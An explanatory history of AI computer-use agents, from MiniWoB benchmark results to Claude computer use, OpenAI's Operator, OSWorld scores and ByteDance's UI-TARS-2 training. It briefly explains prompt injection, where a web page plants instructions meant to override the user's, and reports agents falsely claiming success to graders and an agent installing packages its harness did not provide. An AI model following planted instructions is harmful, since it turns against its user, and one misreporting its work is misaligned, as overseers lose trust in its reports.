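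The same assumption helps explain why random actions scored as high as 20.8% overall. On a page with one button that covers ten cells, 120 random actions hit it at least once in 63% of attempts. On longer tasks, though, many mistakes are not harmless. Forwarding the wrong message or submitting a half-empty form ends the attempt, and stray letters in a text box stay there until the agent deletes them. The true odds for the e-mail task are probably between the two estimates. The calculation also treats entering "Krista" as one action. If the agent must type the name letter by letter, the task takes nine actions instead of four and the odds are far worse.

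Liu and colleagues counted over 200 elements on the Alaska Airlines form and at least 11 actions in a typical attempt. They estimated that the probability of a random agent getting any positive reward is below $10^{-20}$. The partial credit for correct fields hardly helps, because the agent earns none until it has filled in every required field.

A policy that already tends toward the right actions succeeds far more often. If it gives each right action a probability of one half, it completes the four-action task about once in 16 tries. At one try per ten-second attempt, a million steps allow about 8,300 tries and so produce about 500 successes, each of which makes the right actions more likely next time. To expect just one success in 8,300 tries, the policy needs a probability of about 10% per action on a task of four actions, but 44% on a task of 11. Longer tasks therefore require a much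 better starting policy, and more practice does little to make up for a worse one, since doubling the number of tries lowers the probability needed for the 11-action task only from 44% to about 41%.

Behavioural cloning was supposed to provide this starting point. With 17 hours of demonstrations, it raised success on MiniWoB by only four percentage points, and Liu and colleagues noted that in the 2017 experiments it often failed to improve on reinforcement learning alone. DeepMind researchers later collected about 6,300 hours of demonstrations and concluded that the main problem in 2017 had been too little data. For OpenAI's ChatGPT agent of 2025, pretraining provided the starting point. Isa Fulford, who worked on the agent, told an interviewer, according to The Decoder, that before reinforcement learning begins, "the model must be good enough to achieve a basic completion of tasks".

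Karpathy later also blamed much of the failure on sparse reward. Liu and colleagues, who included Shi and Liang from the original team, had already written in February 2018 that sparse rewards prevented the World of Bits agent from learning successfully, even with a moderate number of demonstrations. They had a reason to stress the problem, since they were introducing a method for dealing with it. The arithmetic supports their explanation for the e-mail and flight tasks, but sparse reward does not explain why the agent so often clicked the wrong colour when one click was enough.

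## The MiniWoB tasks from 2018 to 2023

Researchers kept using the MiniWoB tasks for years after the 2017 project. The small web pages and their verifiers stayed much the same, while the agents changed in what they could see, how many demonstrations they had and whether they started from a pretrained model, so the benchmark is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on what computer control lacked in 2017. By 2023, agents of several designs scored about as well as people, who average roughly 94 out of 100.

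### Demonstrations as a guide to exploration

In February 2018, Liu and colleagues introduced workflow-guided exploration to address sparse reward. A network that clones only a few demonstrations tends to memorise them. Workflow-guided exploration instead uses demonstrations to limit what the agent tries.

Suppose a person has recorded how to forward an e-mail from Bob. A program turns each recorded action into several more general descriptions. The first click might become "click an element near the text 'Bob'", which suits only this inbox, or "click any block on the page", which allows far too much. A workflow has one description for each step, such as clicking an e-mail title, clicking a Forward button, typing in a text box and clicking Send. In a new inbox, the agent picks a description for each step and acts at random on one of the elements that fit it. The probability of picking description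 $z$ at step $t$ of demonstration $d$ is

$$\pi_w(z \mid d, t) \propto \exp(\psi_{z,t,d})$$

where each $\psi$ is a single number that rises when the description leads to reward. This choice ignores what is on the page, so the agent has few numbers to learn and learns them quickly.

Workflows greatly improve an agent's odds of finding the right actions by chance because they limit its choices. A MiniWoB page has about 10 to 50 elements. An agent that has to pick the right one out of 50 four times in a row, choosing at random, succeeds about once in 6 million attempts. If the workflow leaves five candidates at each step, the agent succeeds once in 625 attempts.

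Workflows alone are too crude to solve most tasks, but they only have to succeed occasionally, because Liu and colleagues trained a neural network on the successful attempts. On the e-mail inbox task, the workflows succeeded in 3% of attempts and the network in 99%. The same network reached only 43% when it learned by the 2017 procedure of cloning followed by reinforcement learning.

The gap was wider on some of the harder tasks that Liu and colleagues added in MiniWoB++. When the agent had to tick 5 to 12 checkboxes, the 2017 procedure scored 0% and guided exploration scored 84%. The cloned agent tended to press Submit too early, probably because every demonstration included that click while the boxes varied. But guided exploration scored 0% on a task of up to 12 steps that required acting on every matching post in a social media feed.

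Liu and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations on several of the hardest tasks. Guided exploration with 10 demonstrations earned more reward than the 2017 procedure with 1,000, and they based their claim of a more than 100-fold gain in efficiency on this comparison. On a copy of the Alaska Airlines form, guided exploration earned an average reward of 0.97 with one demonstration, compared with the 2017 agent's 0.57.

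### The effect of reading the page as text

Part of this improvement came from changing the agent's inputs and actions, not from exploration. The agent now received the DOM instead of working from the screen, and it chose an element to click, or an element and a phrase from the instruction to type into it. It no longer had to find anything on the screen or spell a word.

The scores that Humphreys and colleagues collected let us roughly separate the effects of the two changes. The middle column of the table shows scores for the new network with DOM access and the 2017 training procedure. This network had 10 demonstrations per task, compared with about 200 in 2017.

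| Task | 2017 agent | DOM access, 2017 procedure | DOM access, guided exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click a named colour | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Click a named link | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Log in | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Find a search result | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| Act on an e-mail | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.99 |

DOM access was enough for clicking colours, clicking links and logging in. The search and e-mail tasks also needed better exploration. Some of these scores are estimates from charts, and the network changed along with its input, but the differences are too large for either to matter much.

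Other researchers trained agents without demonstrations by giving them access to the DOM. Humphreys and colleagues list DOM-Q-Net, a 2019 system that used only reinforcement learning and scored 1.00 on logging in, finding a search result and picking a date. Sparse reward was therefore a much smaller obstacle when the agent chose among a few dozen labelled elements instead of positions on a screen. But these systems lacked general mouse and keyboard control.

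### Human-level scores without a language model

In 2022 Humphreys and colleagues at DeepMind returned to mouse and keyboard control and to the 2017 combination of cloning and reinforcement learning. They paid 77 people to record 2.4 million demonstrations of all 104 MiniWoB++ tasks, about 23,000 per task. The agent saw the screenshot and the DOM. Its network was much larger than the one from 2017, but it had no pretrained language model and began with a vocabulary of only 370 words. The team trained it with cloning and reinforcement learning at the same time, giving them equal weight.

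The agent matched the average human score across the 104 tasks. *From Pixels to UI Actions* gives averages for 59 of them, on which the agent scored 96.3 and people scored 94.3.

Neither cloning nor reinforcement learning was enough by itself. With cloning alone, the agent averaged 38.7 on the same 59 tasks. On the task of forwarding an e-mail, cloning alone succeeded in 1% of attempts and the combination in 100%. Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, estimated from DeepMind's charts that reinforcement learning alone scored zero on that task. This fits how sparse reward works, since a 1% success rate gives an agent plenty of rewards to learn from when it can make thousands of attempts.

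Humphreys and colleagues then reduced the number of demonstrations. With a thousandth of the data, about six hours of recordings, the agent did no better than with reinforcement learning alone. Its score kept rising as they added data, up to the full 6,300 hours. They concluded from this that the 2017 team had too little data.

The experiment supports this conclusion for DeepMind's own agent, but it doesn't show that more data would have made the 2017 agent succeed. DeepMind's agents in this comparison also trained for 2 billion frames, or about 19 million per task, compared with one million steps in 2017. Humphreys and colleagues ran each condition only once, so small differences between conditions mean little.

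The DOM mattered even more. With only the screenshot, the agent's performance fell by 75%. Removing the screenshot instead lowered performance much less, even on tasks about drawn shapes, because the page code listed the shapes. So even with several hundred times as much demonstration data as in 2017, an agent that began with no knowledge of language or web pages could not do these tasks well from the screen alone.

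*From Pixels to UI Actions* reports that the agent's score fell by about 10% without its list of ready-made text to type. The agent had learned from the demonstrators to highlight words in the instruction and drag them into the form.

Humphreys and colleagues also tested for transfer between tasks, which OpenAI had hoped for in Universe. They compared one agent trained on all 104 tasks with separate agents for each task. For the same number of training frames per task, the joint agent scored much higher. This is good evidence that an agent learns a web task faster when it also practises others, but Humphreys and colleagues didn't report scores on tasks that the agent had never practised.

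The time needed for demonstrations would be a serious problem outside the benchmark. They took about 60 hours for each small task, and an ordinary computer can be used for many thousands of larger ones. Even with demonstrations, the agent scored zero on the terminal task, which requires finding and deleting a file with typed Unix commands. Most of the human participants had never used a Unix terminal and needed training first.

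### Language models trained on a few demonstrations

Google researchers tried to replace most of the demonstrations with pretraining. In *Understanding HTML with Large Language Models*, Gur, Nachum and colleagues (2022) took language models already trained on large amounts of general text and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on 12,000 public demonstrations of 62 MiniWoB tasks. The model received the instruction, its own past actions and the page's HTML (the code from which a browser builds the DOM). It then wrote its next action as text, identifying an element by number.

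That is about 190 demonstrations per task, almost the same as in 2017. The training method was also plain behavioural cloning, which had achieved very little in 2017. To measure what pretraining added, Gur and colleagues trained the same networks on the same demonstrations, starting from random weights.

| Model | Success with pretraining | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| T5, 800 million parameters | 46.4% | 18.1% |
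| LaMDA, 1 billion parameters | 48.8% | 15.6% |
| T5, 3 billion parameters | 51.8% | 11.1% |

Pretraining raised success by a factor of 2.5 to almost 5. Without it, the larger T5 did worse than the smaller one, so adding parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) didn't help on its own.

The gap exaggerates the difference in understanding, because the models without pretraining often wrote commands in an invalid format, which failed however well the model had read the page. The models without pretraining did about as well as the pretrained ones on tasks that only required matching text, but fell behind on tasks such as ticking several checkboxes. Although T5 had seen no HTML in pretraining, what it had learned from ordinary text helped it read web pages.

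Gur and colleagues' best model beat DeepMind's behavior-cloned agent by 16 percentage points on 48 shared tasks. They report using 192 times less data, though the ratio per task is closer to 120 because DeepMind's data covered more tasks. Their model remained far behind DeepMind's full agent, which was also trained with reinforcement learning.

### Prompting without any training

Kim and colleagues did no training. They used OpenAI's general language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and put two or three demonstrations of each task into the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. The models read the page's HTML and wrote commands to click elements or type text.

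Much of the work went into getting usable commands out of the model. In an e-mail task, the model first writes a plan. After a second prompt it looks for problems with the plan, and after a third it improves the plan. At each step the model proposes an action, such as clicking the e-mail from Bob, and then rewrites it to name an actual element of the page. If the software can't carry out the command, the model gets up to three chances to correct the format.

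Kim and colleagues' agent averaged a 90.6% success rate with GPT-3.5, and 94.0% when GPT-4 replaced it on some tasks. They reported that it needed 11,000 times fewer demonstrations than DeepMind's agent. It succeeded every time on the terminal task. DeepMind's agent had failed to learn this task from thousands of recordings, but a language model's training data, drawn from a large part of the web, includes many explanations of Unix commands.

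But pretraining on text was not enough. The original GPT-3 did poorly in the same set-up, and success improved with later versions that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Success on simple tasks also fell by 60% when Kim and colleagues removed the step that corrects the format of commands. The agent scored 40% at counting shapes because it had no screenshot and couldn't see them. It also planned poorly, scoring 56% at tic-tac-toe and 20% at guessing a number from feedback, a task that can take more than 50 steps.

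### Demonstrations made by other agents

In *Multimodal Web Navigation with Instruction-Finetuned Foundation Models*, Furuta, Lee and colleagues (2023) returned to fine-tuning but used demonstrations from AI agents. They ran Gur and colleagues' model 100 times on each task, collected 2,800 successful attempts and trained a new model on them. That model made 10,000 attempts at each task, which produced 347,000 demonstrations. A prompted language model supplied another 54,000 for tasks that remained difficult.

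The final agent, WebGUM, combined a language model that Google had trained to follow instructions with a pretrained image model. It reached 94.2% on 56 tasks. As Furuta and colleagues stress, WebGUM itself learned entirely from stored data, without the live practice that reinforcement learning requires. But the agents that produced the data had practised on the tasks hundreds of thousands of times, and the verifiers identified their successes, so the whole process has much in common with reinforcement learning.

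The first-stage result is better evidence for the value of pretraining. A small version of WebGUM, with 310 million parameters, scored 61.1% using only the 2,800 demonstrations. In the same comparison, DeepMind's cloned agent scored 32.0% using 2.4 million demonstrations.

Furuta and colleagues also measured how much the screenshots helped. WebGUM scored 88.7% with HTML alone and 94.2% with HTML and screenshots. When they gave the full model blank white images instead, it scored 90.9%, so about three points of the gain depended on what the images contained. The gain from screenshots varied widely between tasks and was 50 percentage points for flight booking.

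### Working from pixels alone

All the successful agents so far had read the page's code. *From Pixels to UI Actions*, from Google researchers, comes closest of these papers to the original ambition. Its agent, Pix2Act, received only a screenshot with the instruction printed at the top and output mouse and keyboard actions. It chose click positions from a 32-by-32 grid.

Pix2Act started from Pix2Struct, a model with 282 million parameters. Pix2Struct was pretrained to write simplified HTML for many web pages from screenshots with parts hidden. This required reading text in an image, recognising buttons and boxes, and matching each label to its box. The DOM had given earlier agents much of this information.

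The researchers then used behavioural cloning to train Pix2Act on about a million of DeepMind's demonstrations, covering 59 tasks. Pix2Act scored 66.5, compared with 17.1 for the same network without pretraining. DeepMind's own cloned agent had scored 38.7 on these tasks, although it could read the DOM as well as the screen. All three agents learned from largely the same demonstrations, so this is the clearest evidence from MiniWoB that the right pretraining can make up for a lack of access to the DOM.

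Pretraining also helped with unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers left nine tasks out of the training data, Pix2Act scored 28.3 on them with pretraining and 7.6 without it. Pix2Act had learned some general skill, but its score on these tasks was still less than half the 65.5 it reached when the training data included them.

The last step was to improve the agent through practice. The researchers used tree search, a method of trying out several possible continuations before choosing an action. In situation $s$, the search explores the action $a$ with the highest value of

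$$Q(s,a) + c\, p(a \mid s)\, \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + n(s,a)}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average result so far after taking that action, $p(a \mid s)$ is the probability that Pix2Act gives it, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the situation, $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and $c$ is a constant. The search therefore spends most of its tries on actions that the model already considers likely, and moves on if they turn out badly. The model's prior limits exploration much as the workflows had in 2018, but nobody has to write a language for describing the steps.

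Tree search raised the cloned model's score from 66.5 to 91.7 without further training, so the right action was evidently often among the model's leading candidates even when it wasn't the first choice. The researchers then trained Pix2Act on the successful searches and repeated the process. After two rounds and 826,000 practice attempts, Pix2Act scored 96.2 without searching, slightly above the human average of 94.3.

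Tree search needs a way to return to an earlier state and try something else, and it needs a verifier for every task. Real software rarely provides either. For example, an agent can't undo a purchase to see whether another one would have been better.

### How far the scores are comparable

The main results since 2022 look like this.

| Agent | Input | Pretrained | Demonstrations | Average score |
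|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, cloning only | DOM and screen | no | 2.4 million | 32.0 |
| DeepMind, full training | DOM and screen | no | 2.4 million | 93.5 |
| Fine-tuned T5 | HTML | yes | 12,000 | 48.4 |
| Prompted GPT-4 | HTML | yes | about 100 | 94.0 |
| WebGUM | HTML and screen | yes | 401,000, from other agents | 94.2 |
| Pix2Act, cloning only | screen | yes | about 1 million | 66.5 |
| Pix2Act, full training | screen | yes | about 1 million | 96.2 |

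Small differences between these scores aren't meaningful, because the researchers tested their agents on different sets of tasks. The scores for Pix2Act are averages over 59 tasks, those for GPT-4 over 55, and the rest over 56. The choice of tasks can shift a score by several points. For example, DeepMind's cloned agent scores 32.0 on the 56 tasks and 38.7 on the 59.

The 59 tasks for Pix2Act exclude logging in, forwarding an e-mail, using a search engine, booking a flight and operating a terminal. The researchers left these out for technical reasons, such as the need to scroll or copy text in ways their software didn't support, and not because the agent did badly. But the 2017 agent had scored close to zero on these tasks, among others, and they are the most like office work. Pix2Act's better-than-human average therefore doesn't show whether an agent could have done them from the screen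 alone in 2023.

Kim and colleagues left out flight booking and several date-picking tasks because the pages' HTML was too long for the language models. They also cut the simulated inboxes in some tasks to three to six messages. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have been trained on the tasks' code, because MiniWoB had been public for years. OpenAI has not published the models' training data.

The controls also differed. The agents built by Gur, Kim, Furuta and their colleagues could click an element by naming it. DeepMind's agent had to move a pointer, but it could choose its text from a list. It also worked in real time, while the pages in the Pix2Act tests stayed still or had their animations switched off.

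Comparisons within a single paper avoid most of these problems. In these comparisons, removing pretraining cut success from 51.8% to 11.1% for the largest T5 and from 66.5 to 17.1 for Pix2Act. DeepMind's result still shows that an agent could reach human-level scores on MiniWoB without pretraining if it had page code, a very large number of demonstrations and a great deal of practice. Pretraining made most of the demonstrations unnecessary and, for Pix2Act, the page code too.

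### From small tasks to real websites

High scores on MiniWoB were weak evidence that an agent could use real websites, partly because real pages are much larger. Gur and colleagues reported that some contain thousands of elements, far more than their models could process at once, and called this the major bottleneck.

Agents could also fail when a familiar page changed in ways a person wouldn't notice. Furuta and colleagues added irrelevant coordinates to the HTML of MiniWoB pages, as a website's redesign might. Gur and colleagues' model then succeeded in only 6.4% of attempts, while WebGUM succeeded in 62.6%.

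WebShop, a simulated shop with over a million real Amazon products, was an intermediate test. The score measures how well the purchased product matches a written request. Pix2Act scored 46.7 out of 100, and 1.1 without pretraining. WebGUM, which read the page code and used simpler commands, scored 67.5 and in 45% of attempts bought a product that met every requirement.

Furuta and colleagues also tested WebGUM on Mind2Web, a collection of about 2,000 recorded tasks on 137 real websites. They first trained it further on part of the collection, and a separate program narrowed each page to 50 candidate snippets. On new tasks, WebGUM predicted 53.7% of the steps correctly but only 8.5% of the tasks from start to finish. It got 5.2% of the tasks right on websites it had not seen in training and 3.2% on new kinds of website. GPT-4 got 2%.

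Mind2Web is strict: an agent gets credit only for reproducing the recorded steps, even if another route would also have worked. Still, the formula $p^n$ from the arithmetic of sparse reward would predict the gap between success rates on single steps and on whole tasks. An agent that gets each step right 53.7% of the time completes four steps in a row in about 8% of attempts. MiniWoB tasks are so short that an agent could do well on them with an error rate that would make it fail most longer tasks.

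## Claude computer use and OpenAI's Operator, 2024 to 2025

In 2023, agents that matched people on MiniWoB still failed at most tasks from real websites. By January 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released agents that operated real websites or desktop programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard. These were the first widely available agents with the interface that Universe had used in 2016.

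### Three products

Anthropic released its agent on 22 October 2024 as a public beta for software developers. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) calls it "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and lists scrolling, dragging and zooming as difficult for the model. Willison's *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (2024) notes that the developer has to supply the computer. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations for the launch, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage. In another session, it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

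OpenAI followed with Operator on 23 January 2025, releasing it to US subscribers to its Pro plan. Operator worked in a remote web browser and ran on a model called Computer-Using Agent (CUA). OpenAI trained the model to ask the user for confirmation before steps such as sending an e-mail or placing an order, and to decline banking transfers.

ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, had more tools than Operator. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes a virtual computer with a visual browser like Operator's, a faster text-only browser, a terminal for running code and access to APIs. The tools share files, so the agent can download a spreadsheet in the browser and edit it in the terminal. To find a restaurant, it might read reviews in the text browser, then use the visual one to look at photographs of the food and check for free tables.

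So only part of ChatGPT agent is a computer-control agent in the 2016 sense. Claude also had other tools from the start. According to *Claude Controls Computers*, the October 2024 release included a text editor and a terminal.

Text on the screen can also mislead an agent that understands it. In an attack called prompt injection, somebody puts instructions in a web page, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's. The agent of 2017 could hardly read, so it didn't have this weakness. OpenAI reported that CUA recognised all but one of the injections in an early internal test.

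### One cycle of the loop

One of the tasks in OSWorld, the benchmark of real desktop applications, is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." A presentation is already open in LibreOffice Impress, a free program similar to PowerPoint. The first cycle might go like this:

1. **Screenshot.** The harness captures the screen, which is 1,920 by 1,080 pixels in OSWorld, and sends it to the model with the instruction. CUA also receives its earlier screenshots and actions.
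2. **Written reasoning.** The model writes a short note to itself: the slides are in a panel on the left, the last two are numbers 11 and 12, and it has to select both before it can duplicate them.
3. **Choice of action.** It decides to start with a left click on slide 11.
4. **Coordinates.** It turns "slide 11" into a position and writes a command such as click(130, 820). This is the grounding step.
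5. **New screenshot.** The harness carries out the click and captures the screen again. If slide 11 now has a highlighted border, the model goes on to slide 12. If a menu has opened instead, the model can close it and try again.

The written reasoning was new, since the World of Bits agent had gone straight from the screen to an action, about 12 times a second. OpenAI says that reasoning in words improves CUA's performance because the model can evaluate what it sees, keep track of intermediate steps and adapt. The formula $p^n$ gives the chance of completing a long task if one wrong action ruins the attempt. An agent that notices a mistake can often repair it, so its chance can be higher.

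Clicking in the right place was a separate difficulty. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes Claude as counting the pixels to where it needs to click, and calls training for this skill "critical". The post also compares Claude's view of the screen to a flipbook, because Claude sees a series of still pictures and can miss a notification that appears between two of them. An agent that stops to write out its reasoning could not have kept up with Universe's racing games, which kept running while the agent chose its next action, but office software mostly waits for input.

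### What the companies disclosed about training

Anthropic trained Claude in computer use with only a few basic programs, including a text editor and a calculator, and no internet access. The company was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other programs, and observed that Claude corrected itself and retried when it met an obstacle.

This is close to the transfer between programs that Sutskever had hoped for in 2016. But the post gives no amounts of data, doesn't name the training method and reports no test with and without the extra programs. Claude had already learned a great deal about software from text and images, so training on a calculator may mainly have taught it to find positions on a screen and act on them, rather than how to edit a presentation.

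OpenAI disclosed only that CUA combines the vision of GPT-4o, its general model at the time, with reasoning trained through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own trials suggest that CUA's skill did not carry over equally well to all software. CUA created a shopping list in the organiser Todoist in 10 out of 10 attempts, but formatted text correctly in an online HTML editor in only 4 out of 10. OpenAI explained that CUA performs poorly on interfaces it seldom used in training. The wording of the request also mattered. CUA found a suitable London concert hall in 3 out of 10 attempts, but in 8 out of 10 when the request gave exact hours and suggested looking at the website's filters.

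The developers of ChatGPT agent described its training in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. They gave the model its tools and a varied set of hard tasks, and rewarded it for completing them correctly and efficiently. Edward Sun said the training used hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once, while his colleague Casey Chu said "thousands of VMs, maybe".

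Chu said that a model needs basic competence before reinforcement learning, a remark The Decoder wrongly attributed to Isa Fulford. He added that his team had spent two or perhaps three years getting the model to the point where it could reason about a page and understand its visual elements. The World of Bits team had tried to reach the same point with 17 hours of demonstrations.

When the interviewer, Sonya Huang, recalled World of Bits as a problem that had been far too unbounded, Chu replied that the project had "a very long lineage" going back to about 2017 and that the computer-use part was codenamed "World of Bits 2". Asked what had changed, he named the scale of training, in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, but didn't say which mattered more. Picking a date from a calendar, a problem in MiniWoB, was still difficult. Fulford said it was, for some reason, "just the hardest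 task".

### How OSWorld works

The main measure of these agents was OSWorld, a benchmark that Xie, Zhang and colleagues released with their paper *OSWorld* in April 2024. It has 369 tasks on the Ubuntu operating system, in programs for web browsing, e-mail, spreadsheets, documents, presentations, image editing, video and coding. About a quarter of the tasks involve several programs. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours preparing the tasks, many of which came from tutorials and user forums.

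Each task runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the researchers can reset to a saved state. A configuration file sets up the machine, often with work already under way and documents open. The agent then sends mouse and keyboard commands, or declares the task finished or impossible.

A script checks the result. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies from the browser, for example, the script reads the browser's cookie data and looks for any that remain. The agent can reach the right final state by any route, unlike in Mind2Web, where it had to reproduce recorded steps. This approach required 134 different checking functions, and the students spent about two hours per task writing and testing the check.

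For the human baseline, computer science students who were new to both the tasks and the software attempted every task. They completed 72.4%, with a median time of 112 seconds per task. Their success rate hardly varied between kinds of software.

Thirty of the tasks are impossible, usually because the program lacks the feature the user wants, and an agent gets full credit for saying so. An agent that declared every task impossible would therefore score 8.1%, which is higher than the 5.8% scored by the best screenshot-only agent of April 2024.

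### Scores from April 2024 to the end of 2025

| Date | Agent | Score | Steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Gemini Pro Vision, screenshots only | 5.8% | 15 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4, accessibility tree only | 12.2% | 15 |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, screenshots only | 14.9% | not given |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0% | more, number not given |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's CUA | 38.1% | highest limit OpenAI tested |
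| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | several limits tested |
| July 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.8% | several limits tested |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 61% | not given |
| October 2025 | OSAgent | 76.3% | not given |
| | People | 72.4% | |

In April 2024, GPT-4 working from a text list of the elements on the screen and their positions did twice as well as any model working from screenshots alone. Xie and colleagues found that the models with screenshots often missed the right coordinates, repeated the same action and mishandled unexpected windows. Six months later, Claude did better with screenshots alone than GPT-4 had with the list.

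An agent's score depends heavily on how many steps it is allowed. Claude's score rose by almost half with more steps, and in XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored between 9.1% and 23.0% depending on the limit. Most OSWorld tasks take fewer than ten actions if nothing goes wrong, so extra steps probably help mainly by letting the agent recover from mistakes. A higher step limit for CUA may explain part of the gap between its 38.1% and Claude's 14.9%.

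XLANG Lab, which created OSWorld, obtained the July 2025 scores by rerunning the agents after addressing about 300 reported faults in the benchmark. CoACT-1 is an agentic framework. Such frameworks typically give different models different jobs, such as planning and finding positions on the screen. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from AIgazine, which attributes it to Behnam Neyshabur and the Anthropic team.

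OSAgent was the first of these systems to pass the human baseline, but its maker, the AGI Company, reported the score itself. Steel.dev, which tracks such results, notes that the company trained the agent on OSWorld's own virtual machines, so the score is weaker evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar software. Scores still kept rising, and by August 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% with a 100-step limit, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*.

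Browser tasks show a similar but smaller gain. On WebArena, which uses working imitations of websites, OpenAI reported 58.1% for CUA and 78.2% for people. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT agent that can complete tasks using its own computer* gives 65.4% for ChatGPT agent.

### How much of OSWorld requires the screen

In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI examined every OSWorld task and concluded that the scores are hard to interpret. About 15% of the tasks require only a terminal, such as forcing a frozen program to quit from the command line. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with a script. For example, it can fill the blank cells of a spreadsheet with a few lines of Python instead of by hand, as a person would. Epoch AI found Claude Sonnet 4 installing software packages for editing spreadsheets even when its harness included no tool for running code.

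A rough calculation suggests that the use of code can't account for all of the improvement. Even if Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved all of these tasks, 45% of the benchmark, with code, it would still have had to solve about 29% of the rest to reach 61%. The best screenshot-only agent of April 2024 could have solved at most 11% of the rest, even if all its successes were there. This calculation ignores the impossible tasks and the changes to the benchmark. The objection is also weaker for an agent limited to mouse and keyboard, which has to open the terminal on the screen and read the output there.

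Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. For example, one task asks for a rental car from the 10th to the 11th, and the agent passes only if it sets both times to noon, even though the request doesn't mention a time. In a task about zooming out of a spreadsheet, any reduction passes, even if it makes the text unreadable. Such errors can raise or lower a score, so they make small differences between agents meaningless, but they don't explain a rise from 6% to 61%.

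The changes to the benchmark are a bigger problem for comparisons over time. The July 2025 revision altered most of the instructions and checks, and XLANG Lab has since changed another 10% of the instructions. If the repairs made impossible tasks possible, scores would rise without any improvement in the agents. The rise to 38.1% came before the July revision, but later scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. The human baseline of 72.4% is also from 2024, and people might do better on the repaired tasks, so a higher score doesn't establish that an agent is better than people.

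Epoch AI concluded that much of the rise reflects real improvement in computer use. Its more important reservation about high scores is that most of the tasks, though realistic, are small parts of a larger job, such as adding page numbers to a document. The median task takes six actions. By the formula $p^n$, an agent that completes 61% of six-action tasks gets about 92% of its actions right, and at that rate it would complete a 50-action task less than 2% of the time. The real odds are better because agents can recover from mistakes, but OSWorld provides little evidence of how much better, since only about 5% of its tasks take more than 50 steps.

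### Operator on live websites

A second criticism concerned web agents. OpenAI had reported that CUA completed 87% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a benchmark on live websites, but acknowledged that most of them were relatively simple. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built an agent that could only search Google and open one of the results, and it solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks. They also found that the benchmark's automatic grader often disagreed with human judges, partly because it marked tasks as completed when agents wrongly reported success.

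Their replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. More than half of the tasks come from Mind2Web, the collection on which WebGUM had failed. The researchers told the agents not to use Google Search, and at least two people judged every attempt.

| Agent | Success on Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% |
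| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |

In these results, Operator's success rate on the live web was 61%, compared with the 87% claimed. Three newer agents, including Anthropic's first computer-use model, did no better than SeeAct, which dates from early 2024. For those agents, "illusion" is a fair description. But Anthropic's next model, released four months after its first, scored nearly twice as high on the same tasks, with people as judges. That is better evidence of progress than any of the OSWorld scores, because neither lenient scripts nor a revised benchmark can explain the gain.

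Later results from other agents were lower. In October 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reported Online-Mind2Web results for 12 language models using two publicly available harnesses, SeeAct and Browser Use. The best combination, GPT-5 with SeeAct, scored 42.3%. This was above SeeAct's earlier 30.7% but well below Operator's score, which suggests that a newer general model doesn't necessarily match one trained to use a browser. The comparison is loose, however, because the websites had changed between the tests. GPT-5 with SeeAct cost about 57 cents per task, while Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser Use cost over five dollars and scored slightly lower.

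Xue and colleagues traced 58% of Operator's failures to filters and sorting. Operator often overlooked a price range or a date in the request, or entered the wrong values. It was also slow, taking 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed, and up to 44 minutes on difficult ones. Operator succeeded on 83% of the tasks that take a person five steps or fewer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 90%. The average success rate across all six agents was 32 percentage points lower on tasks of six to ten steps, and another 15 points lower on tasks of 11 steps or more.

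## Reinforcement learning on top of pretrained models

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI disclosed enough to show how much of its agent's ability came from trial and error. Other developers have published their training methods in detail since 2025. They followed the plan behind Universe, in which an agent practises in many environments and learns from reward, but they started from a pretrained model. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, gives one of the fullest accounts in its *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025). UI-TARS-2 operates computers, phones and websites, and plays browser games.

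### How ByteDance trained UI-TARS-2

UI-TARS-2 began as Seed-thinking-1.6, a general model with 230 billion parameters. ByteDance first continued its pretraining on a broad mix of data, including software tutorials, instructional videos and recordings of people using computers. Public recordings soon ran out, and many showed what people did but not why. ByteDance therefore installed a recording tool on annotators' own computers and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Some annotators were experts, and others were novices who worked out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error.

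The second stage was a form of behavioural cloning designed to cover situations that ordinary demonstrations miss. ByteDance had the current version of the agent attempt tasks, and at each step a person either accepted the action it proposed or replaced it with a better one. The recordings therefore covered the screens that the agent tended to reach.

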